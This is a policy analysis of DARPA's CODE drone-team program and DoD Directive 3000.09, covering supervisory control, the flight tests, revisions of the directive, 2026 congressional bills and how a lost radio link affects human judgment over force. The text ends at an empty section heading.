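# DARPA's CODE drone teams, DoD Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over force

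## What CODE was and what its supervisor did

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology projects for the US military. A denied environment is an area where an enemy jams or threatens radio links, satellite navigation and aircraft. The program produced software that lets a group of drones search for targets and attack them as a team while one person supervises the group. DARPA called this person the mission supervisor or mission commander. DARPA asked companies for proposals in April 2014, presented the program to the public in January 2015 and passed the software to the Navy in 2019.

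Since 2012, a Pentagon policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, has required that weapons with autonomous functions allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." CODE put one person in charge of several aircraft meant for strike missions, over a radio link that DARPA expected an enemy to attack. Whether that allows enough human judgment depends a good deal on which decisions reached the supervisor and what the aircraft did when the link failed.

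### Why DARPA wanted it

A typical drone of that period needed a dedicated pilot, a sensor operator and a large number of analysts, all working through a data link, according to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), so flying more drones required more crews.

The other problem was that an enemy could jam the link between pilot and aircraft. A drone without CODE then fell back on its last programmed mission, as DARPA (2019) explained at the end of the program. It had little ability to react to a target that had moved or a missile battery that nobody had known about. In *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice inviting companies to two technical meetings, DARPA counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft too. According to the notice, missiles needed no pilot but could not adapt to a changed situation,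 which drones could do only because people were steering them.

DARPA's answer was to have the aircraft help each other. A drone with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable one toward it. Several drones could view the same object from different angles to make it easier to identify. A drone that had lost its navigation could get help from a nearby drone, and a large enough group could overwhelm the defenses. Jean-Charles Ledé, the program's first manager, compared this to the way "wolves hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication."

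The plan had three phases: analysis and design, first flights, and full missions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) put the contractors' share at $54.3 million for all three phases. The whole program cost more. The yearly figures in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) and in the 2017 and 2018 editions of the same document add up to about $128 million for fiscal years 2014 to 2019, though some were planned rather than actual spending.

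### Supervisory control and the "loop"

DARPA's program web page, *CODE*, calls the supervisor's role "supervisory control," meaning that a person sets goals and approves, changes or stops what machines do, without steering them. Popular Science's *DARPA Wants Drones To Hunt In Packs* compared flying an ordinary drone to playing a flight simulator, where the player minds the altitude and fuel of one plane. It described supervising a CODE team as closer to playing a strategy game, where the player picks units, gives them a task and comes back when the situation changes.

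DARPA described the control model in 2015 roughly as follows. Software on each aircraft continuously checks the aircraft's condition and surroundings. The team uses this information to recommend a joint action to the supervisor, who approves it, rejects it, or directs the team to collect more data. If the supervisor approves, the aircraft divide the work among themselves and carry it out while the software continues its checks.

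DARPA's announcement leaves open whether a person would approve each attack. The system described so far seems to require a person's approval for every action, but DARPA also wrote in the same announcement that the aircraft would find targets and "engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement." Rules of engagement are a military's standing orders on when its forces may attack, so the sentence could mean that those orders were approval enough.

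People who write about autonomous weapons describe this difference in terms of a "loop," the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for that person's approval before each attack. A person is *on the loop* if the machine goes ahead by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person is *out of the loop* if the machine attacks and nobody can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies robotic weapons, described such a weapon in Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* as "like a mobile mine that hunts targets on its own."

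The labels apply to tasks more than to whole machines. A drone can choose its own route while a person only watches, but still need a person's approval before it fires. The labels also differ in what happens if the radio link fails. A drone waiting for approval will not attack, while one that needs no approval will go ahead, and its supervisor can no longer stop it.

### What the supervisor saw and clicked

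By mid-2016 DARPA had a prototype of the supervisor's screen. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), the commander circles a few drones on the display and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software makes a sub-team of the circled drones, splits the search among them and gives their earlier tasks to the rest of the team. Researchers worked on how to display the new plan and its effect on the mission's other objectives. Depending on rules set before the mission, the software either carries out the plan at once or waits for the commander's approval.

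That last detail matters more than the voice commands because it means that approval was a setting, at least for some plans, rather than a fixed property of the system. DARPA was describing plans in general and did not specify whether a strike could ever go ahead on the direct setting.

A demonstration video from May 2016 shows a strike, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes it click by click. The supervisor commands four groups of two to four aircraft each, named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco. The supervisor draws a box on the map and orders Disco Group to search for and destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside it. When the aircraft find something there, the screen shows a suggested label, such as antiaircraft gun, and the supervisor clicks to confirm only what the object is. A few seconds later, a tone sounds because Disco Group has a strike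 plan ready. The target is an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system, and the software puts its confidence at 90 percent. The supervisor opens the plan, which has a photo and a small diagram of the expected damage, with a hospital just outside the damaged area, and clicks "Yes."

The supervisor in this video is clearly in the loop, making one decision about the object's identity and another about force. By then, the software has already found the object, proposed a label with a probability, and drawn the edge of the blast, so the supervisor is judging information that the software prepared.

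In another CODE video that Scharre describes, by contrast, aircraft attack a target without asking for permission. Two teams set out to attack a surface-to-air missile that a person has chosen in advance. On the way, a "critical pop-up target" appears. Team A turns to attack it without seeking approval, while Team B continues to the original target and the commander supervises. Scharre interprets this as having a person on the loop, at least for the pop-up target. Both videos are illustrations, not records of flights, so they are stronger evidence of what DARPA and its contractors had in mind than of what the finished software allowed.

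A person could approve each target over a very slow link, provided that some link exists. DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. That is too slow for the high-definition video that drone crews usually watch, but fast enough for still pictures. Scharre estimates that an untrained person can recognize a military vehicle in a snapshot of 10 to 20 kilobytes, or 80 to 160 kilobits, so the link could carry one picture every two or three seconds. The supervisor would lose the continuous view of the surroundings, though, and could miss someone who had just walked into the area.

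The six drones per supervisor cited in press reports was closer to a minimum than a maximum. Popular Science called it a "modest goal." DARPA wrote "six or more" when it launched the program, and by October 2016 it had dropped the number from its program page, which described one commander directing all the unmanned vehicles that a mission required. The four groups in the May 2016 video total somewhere between eight and sixteen aircraft. However, six is the largest number of real aircraft in any CODE flight test that DARPA announced.

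One person can handle that many aircraft only if the aircraft do most things themselves. By June 2016 the program had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors for development. The announcement doesn't list them, but DARPA's 2017 budget document names the leading candidates. Most are coordination that human crews would otherwise do by radio: flying in formation, navigating together without GPS, searching an area with several kinds of sensor at once, relaying messages, and sharing data and tasks in very short transmissions. A few concern the attack itself, such as reassigning targets by priority after the team loses some of its aircraft, or arriving at a moving target from several directions at the same moment.

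### The flight tests

Phase 1 demonstrations ran in simulation. For Phase 2, DARPA hired two competing teams, led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and both flew at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. They modified RQ-23 Tigershark drones so that CODE could control their direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). Each team flew two real aircraft with four simulated teammates. In *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*, Hoffman (2018) reports that the teams demonstrated navigating without GPS, changing formation, finding and engaging ground targets "with minimal supervision," and adapting to lost teammates and unexpected threats. Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objective of setting up the test infrastructure and showed "promising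 progress" toward the collaboration DARPA wanted. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

The larger tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the team its objectives and supervised it at the start. The testers then degraded or cut off communications, and in some scenarios the aircraft had neither communications nor GPS for extended periods. The aircraft kept the mission plan and continued "without live human direction." They navigated, searched, and located and engaged targets, including pop-up targets that were not in the plan, while a simulated air defense network opposed them.

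The jamming was simulated too. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied a test network that fed artificial conditions into the flying drones and generated enemy targets, threats and virtual teammates. The laboratory's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* describes a workstation where the test director had software switches for denying services such as communications. This is a sensible way to test how the software behaves once a link is gone, but it is less informative about real jamming, which may come and go and may cut off only some of the aircraft.

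DARPA held the final demonstration at Yuma in February 2019, with six Tigersharks and four runs. It counted up to 14 virtual aircraft, while Johns Hopkins APL counted 24. Neither explains the difference, but the 2018 series also had 24, so APL may have carried that figure over. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA wanted to equip, and the testers scaled the threats down to match.

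None of these accounts mentions the release of a weapon. The Tigersharks carried sensors and stood in for strike aircraft, and the targets in the final demonstration were virtual. In its 2018 budget document, DARPA planned for a single commander to give "authorization to engage simulated targets." Where the announcements describe CODE aircraft "engaging" something, the attack was almost certainly simulated.

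The same budget document lists missions with communications denied, and the 2018 announcement reports engagements under those conditions. DARPA did not say who or what authorized an engagement once the commander was out of reach, the detail that matters most for human judgment. The commander may have approved particular targets or a class of targets before communications were lost, or the software may have proceeded under preset rules. DARPA's announcements also contain no figures on how often the aircraft picked the wrong object, so "successfully" in these texts means little more than that the team completed its objectives.

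### After DARPA

In 2019 DARPA closed its part of the program, and Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft, took over the software and a repository of tested algorithms. The command offered both to the rest of the military. On October 28, 2020, the drone maker General Atomics flew CODE on its jet-powered Avenger to support air-to-air targeting missions (GA-ASI, 2020). DARPA had started with only ground and sea targets.

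The Pentagon's plans for autonomous drones have since grown well beyond one software program. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for initial operations is October 1, 2027, although Congress would have to authorize the command.

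## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement in January 2023. DARPA began and finished CODE under the 2012 version. The policy covers armed systems with autonomous functions, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

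The central requirement is worded almost identically in both versions of the directive. Developers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Because the requirement includes commanders, some of the judgment can come from an officer who decides, perhaps hours before an attack, whether to send the weapon at all.

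### Three classes of weapon

How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

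Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and home in. A person has to make only the selection. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make the missile's sensor likely to detect only the selected target.

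The definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do and as semi-autonomous based on what its users intend it to do, so the same drone could fit either description. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The Pentagon deals with part of this problem by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding who must approve it. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it to become one, without the approval required for the new use.

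The phrase "specific target group" does the most to separate the classes. In 2023 the Department of Defense defined it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. The definition explicitly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, though Just Security treats this exclusion as something readers might infer from the examples.

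Just Security makes a stronger point with a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. This question could easily arise for a drone team that searches an area and attacks what it finds there.

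### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before operational use. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantially modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both steps again.

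Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend occupied bases or crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. Since 2023, operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles have also been exempt. Both defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target "materiel," meaning equipment rather than people. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

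That leaves two main groups for senior review: autonomous weapons meant for attack rather than defense, and autonomous weapons that select people as targets. Weapons exempt from the review must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment. The developers of a semi-autonomous missile, for example, show this through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons.

Reviewers check each weapon against a set of requirements rather than a list of forbidden weapons. Before development, the requirements include that the design allows enough human judgment, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, reviewers check that tests have demonstrated these abilities. If the need is urgent, any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to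 waive the review.

Congress has tried to learn more about how this works through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three requirements. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver, describe the weapon and explain the waiver.

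The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. This makes the standard harder to interpret, because a series of published decisions would show what the reviewers consider appropriate.

### The duties that give the standard content

Most of the directive's substance is in the duties surrounding the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The military must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within a time frame and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

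The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and must teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. People who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Lawyers must review each weapon before the military acquires it.

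Weapons that use AI must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of these requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, which is hard to do over a jammed radio link.

The directive allows some risk of unintended attacks. In 2023 the Department of Defense added an explanation that minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive also sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise and no minimum time for a decision. Both omissions matter for a system like CODE, where a single supervisor receives strike plans from several groups of aircraft.

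### Judgment over force, not control of each shot

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Sayler reads the policy as requiring human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A person could assess the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate autonomously.

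Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, likewise argued in 2025 that the policy does not require a human in the loop. Neither version of the directive contains that phrase. The directive also has a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every attack.

People can exercise judgment at different stages. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator judges which target or group of targets to attack. With an autonomous weapon, people may have to judge in advance the kind of target, the area, the time limit and the chance that civilians are nearby. Even careful advance judgments can go out of date while the weapon is in the air.

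### Is the standard too vague?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, understandably objects that the phrase is too vague to bind anyone. The 2023 glossary has 17 entries, including "failure" and "operator," but none for "appropriate" or "human judgment." Senior reviewers get little help either, because the test they must apply repeats the phrase, requiring them to verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment."

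US officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Just Security adds other factors, such as the weapon's function, the time available and how the weapon might fail.

This reply has considerable merit. When a ship's crew faces a salvo of incoming missiles, a rule that someone must approve each interception could get the crew killed, and the interceptors are aimed at missiles, not people. The supervisor of a drone searching for vehicles near a town may have more time and far more reason to look closely. Any fixed level of human judgment strict enough for the drone would be too strict for the ship.

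But a standard that varies can still include examples and a minimum. The Pentagon provided both for "specific target group" in 2023, when it listed three groups that qualify and said what does not. It could do the same for "appropriate," for example by describing a few attacks and the judgment each one needs. The need for flexibility only partly explains its choice to leave this out.

Dan Saxon, a legal scholar, raised a related worry in *A Human Touch*, a 2016 book chapter on how to interpret the phrase. Saxon expected the growing speed of autonomous weapons, and the military advantage it brings, to eventually make the standard ineffective. The officials' reply makes this worry more serious, because if the required level of judgment depends on the time available, faster combat lowers the requirement. A military could then end up with almost no human judgment over particular attacks without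 breaking its own rule.

The objection is stronger against the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" than against the directive as a whole. The directive also requires that a weapon stay within its assigned area and that trained operators be able to understand its interface, and testers can check both. They can't check whether a supervisor who had eight seconds and one photograph exercised enough judgment.

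### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 version kept the standard and changed much of what surrounds it. These are the main differences:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the supervised class | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Limits on an attack | Time frame | Time frame and geographic area |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
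| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations; people excluded as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles, and networked defenses located elsewhere; equipment only |
| Weapons outside the exemptions that need senior review | Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | Defined, with general classes excluded |
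| AI | No separate rules | Ethical principles and testing requirements |
| Lost communications | Explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No such rule |
| Waiver of the senior review | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

The definitions also now use "operator" instead of "human operator" throughout, but the glossary defines an operator as a person. Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" lowers the requirement, at least on paper, although no amount of testing could have ensured that a weapon would work as expected against every enemy.

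Other changes made the policy stricter. It now includes an area limit, which matters for any weapon that searches for its targets, since a drone can stay within its time limit and still fly into a place its commander never considered. Reviewers must also check the risk to non-targets. To help decide which weapons need a review, the Pentagon set up an advisory working group and added a flow chart.

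### The ordered revision and the 2027 defense bill

The directive drew wide attention in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of the company's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems."

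A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would keep a rushed revision from putting people at risk. According to DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy might even manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, hoping that host countries would then restrict US bases. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public one.

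The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act on June 10 and approved it 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment." It would also require weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The second phrase also appears in the title of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4.

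The draft repeats the phrase and adds requirements the weapons would have to meet. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for reports of failures and near misses.

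Some of this goes further than the directive, which includes the ability to intervene in an attack only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. If the Senate's list applies to every autonomous weapon at every moment, it would be illegal for a weapon to continue an attack after losing contact with its operator. If the list only requires that a weapon be able to accept supervision when a link exists, much less would change.

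The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a further ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." The scope of that second ban again depends on the undefined word "appropriate." Enforcement could also be weak, because the draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against realistic enemies, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

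The House Armed Services Committee's version is less strict. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Those procedures would help establish who was accountable after an attack that went wrong, but the version doesn't specify how much judgment people must exercise.

The bill then ran into disputes over other issues. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, and that Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran. The weapons provisions were still unsettled in the autumn. On October 22,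 the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*), and no final text appears to have been published by the end of November.

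## How officials placed CODE under the directive, and what happens when the link fails

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, but neither DARPA nor the Pentagon appears to have stated publicly which class a CODE drone team belonged to. DARPA promised that a person would be in charge and used one phrase from the directive in its instructions to developers. A fuller answer requires applying the directive's text to the system, which is hardest when the team loses contact with its supervisor.

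### What officials said about the person in charge

When DARPA presented CODE in January 2015, program manager Jean-Charles Ledé said the aircraft would find and engage targets "all under the command of a single human mission supervisor." This specifies who commands the team, but not what the commander has to approve. The reference to "established rules of engagement," which DARPA repeated in 2018, doesn't specify that either, because such rules can require approval for every target or permit attacks on anything of a certain type. The phrase therefore fits every class in the directive.

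DARPA's announcements from 2015, 2016 and 2018 don't name the directive. The closest official connection is in DARPA's technical description for developers, which *Army of None* quotes. Developers were to provide a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset" so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" or consider other options. ("Chipset" here probably means a set of small pictures cut from the drones' imagery.) Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, recognized the phrase about human judgment as a quotation from it and pointed out that it does not rule out autonomous weapons. The instruction ties human judgment to the pictures a commander receives, so it is little help when the link fails and no pictures arrive.

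Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, whether a person would have to authorize every target. "That final decision is with humans, period," Tousley said, but he was referring to command over the mission. Approval of each target would be "a rule of engagement-dependent decision," and the rules might be looser in an intense war between major powers. Tousley conceded that a swarm running CODE could attack the wrong target. He worried most that autonomy would advance faster than the military's ability to test it. In his view, commanders should decide how much freedom to give the machines, while DARPA's job was to "take that technical question off the table."

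DARPA was building software that could work with more or less human approval, and it left that choice to users. This probably explains the missing classification better than secrecy does.

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, would have been one of the three officials reviewing an autonomous weapon. He told Scharre that the Pentagon had never had anything "even remotely close to autonomously lethal." Kendall had not decided whether a person should intervene at the attack itself or earlier, when someone accepts the rules for identifying a target as hostile. But he thought machines could select enemy radars as targets "relatively soon," and that few people would object. Air defenses were also the main targets in the CODE videos.

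Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, sounded firmer in a March 2016 interview: "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." He then made an exception for events that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Within a few weeks, he predicted that it would become clear in the next 10 to 15 years when and where to delegate authority to machines.

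Even the firm part of Work's position allowed weapons a good deal of freedom. In his interview for *Army of None*, he described firing a missile from 150 nautical miles away at an area where sensors had located a Russian battalion, and letting the missile select among tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles. He was also comfortable with weapons that circle an area looking for targets, if the military had estimated the collateral damage and was fairly sure that no friendly forces were there. "Let the weapon decide," he said of that case. Work counted launching the weapon and specifying the type of target as the human decision. The directive uses a different test, so a CODE team hunting for missile launchers by itself could meet Work's standard and still need senior review.

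DARPA's director, Steven Walker, was discussing the uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, not CODE, when he said in 2019 that it was important "to have that lethal decision rest with the human" (Seapower, 2019).

### The rule for a lost link

In a 2018 talk about *Army of None*, Scharre listed what a combat drone might do after an enemy jams its link. It could fly home, keep taking pictures, attack targets people planned in advance, or attack a new target, such as a mobile missile launcher. Someone has to write the choice into the software before takeoff.

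In 2012, the Department of Defense required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if the link weakened or failed, the weapon would "not autonomously select and engage" a target or target group unless an authorized operator had already selected it. Because this was a design requirement, an order to hold fire would not have been enough. The weapon could still finish an attack that an operator had chosen before the link failed. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which select their own targets whether or not the link works.

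The 2023 directive omits the sentence, and the Department of Defense does not appear to have explained why. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated edition of the new text, Scharre (2023) comments on words added to the same paragraph but not on the deletion.

The deletion may matter less than it seems. If developers intend a drone to choose its own targets after it loses its radio link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs the review anyway. A weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must also still break off the attack or get more input, and without a link it can only break off.

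But the old rule did require a specific behavior, which testers could check by cutting the link and seeing whether the drone attacked anything new. The current definition depends on what a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to do, so a weapon could still meet it even if a software fault made it attack a new target. The duty to minimize failures covers such faults, including those caused by jamming, but still allows some unintended attacks.

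### Six drones and a missile battery

Suppose six armed drones run software like CODE's. Their supervisor sits in a crewed aircraft some distance away, and an enemy battery with four missile launchers is somewhere in a valley. The table applies the 2023 definitions and assumes the drones have only the mode described. The duties on testing, training, the interface, legal review and appropriate care apply in every row.

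| Situation | Class | What the team may do | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves each launcher | Semi-autonomous | Attack that launcher, choosing which drone fires and when | No |
| The supervisor approves one known battery | Semi-autonomous | Attack its four launchers in any order | No |
| The supervisor approves "all launchers in the valley" | Autonomous; operator-supervised if the supervisor can stop attacks | Attack the launchers it finds, within limits of time and area | Yes |
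| The link fails after the supervisor approves a launcher | Semi-autonomous | Finish the attack within those limits or break off | No |
| The link fails, then a new battery appears | Semi-autonomous if the design makes the team hold fire; autonomous if it lets the team attack | Avoid or track the battery; attack only if the weapon has clearance as an autonomous one | Yes, if the design allows the attack, unless a defensive exemption applies |

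Approving each launcher is close to what the May 2016 demonstration video showed, in which the supervisor clicked once to confirm what an object was and again later to approve a strike. Only the second click selected a target under the 2012 glossary, which defined selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged." The 2023 glossary defines it as "identification" for engagement, so the difference between the two clicks is less clear.

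CODE's classification could also depend on whether the approval setting in DARPA's 2016 prototype applied to strikes. If the software can carry out strike plans without waiting for approval, the drones have an autonomous mode and need senior review, even if the supervisor approves every launcher as a target.

**Approving a group.** Suppose the supervisor has a photograph of the battery, with four launchers parked around a radar, and approves all four launchers as targets. The drones arrive half an hour later and find five launchers, two of them driving away. If the drones can tell which four were in the photograph, they are still attacking the group the supervisor chose. If they can't, they are attacking vehicles that match a description, and the 2023 definition excludes a mere type of target. Just Security similarly concludes that, in its example of a scattered tank formation, searching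 for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original group was responsible for an unlawful attack.

The 2016 video shows a broader order, to destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside a box on the map. The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group," so a developer could have argued that all the guns in the box were one such group. On that reading, the drones could have lost their link and destroyed every gun they found without breaking the lost-communications rule. They would still have counted as semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. Under the 2023 definition, the guns look much more like a general class of targets within an area. Without the later approval of each strike, the drones would be an autonomous weapon.

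The Pentagon's own examples suggest that the edge of the box does not make the group discrete, though a developer might argue that it does. The examples are a particular flight, formation or flotilla, which a person has already found, whereas the box might be empty. A sensible test would be whether the operator knows that the group exists. Work's battalion would pass because sensors had located it before anyone fired.

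**Losing the link after approval.** Some weapons can already continue an attack if they lose contact after an operator has selected the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the target groups, and the drones could adjust their flight paths and prioritize targets after losing radio contact.

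The main danger is that the approval goes out of date. The approval is probably still sound after two minutes of jamming, but after 40 minutes the launcher may be parked beside a clinic. Besides limits on time and area, the 2023 directive mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints," which could include a ban on firing near civilians if the drone can recognize them. Neither version of the directive sets a maximum time between approval and attack.

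A second battery now switches on its radar while the team is out of contact with its supervisor. A semi-autonomous team has to hold fire, but it can fly around the battery. It could also send one drone back into radio range to ask for approval, which is easier for a team than for a single aircraft. Graphics on DARPA's website showed relay drones connecting a CODE team to a crewed aircraft.

The 2023 directive requires no senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones. This exemption covers only attacks on equipment, which includes a missile battery, though a battery usually has a crew. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could count as "defending" a drone in enemy territory. Scharre notes that, unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, this one is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks.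 The six drones' developers could therefore claim that an attack on the second battery was self-defense and needed no senior review.

The claim is weak on one point, because an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop an attack, and the supervisor of these drones has no way to do so. Yet Breaking Defense interprets a neighboring exemption, for networked defenses, as allowing a weapon to fire after its network goes down. The directive's text does not clearly settle whether a design whose link sometimes fails is acceptable. The problem could not arise under the 2012 version, which had no exemption for defending drones.

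### Stuart Russell's objection

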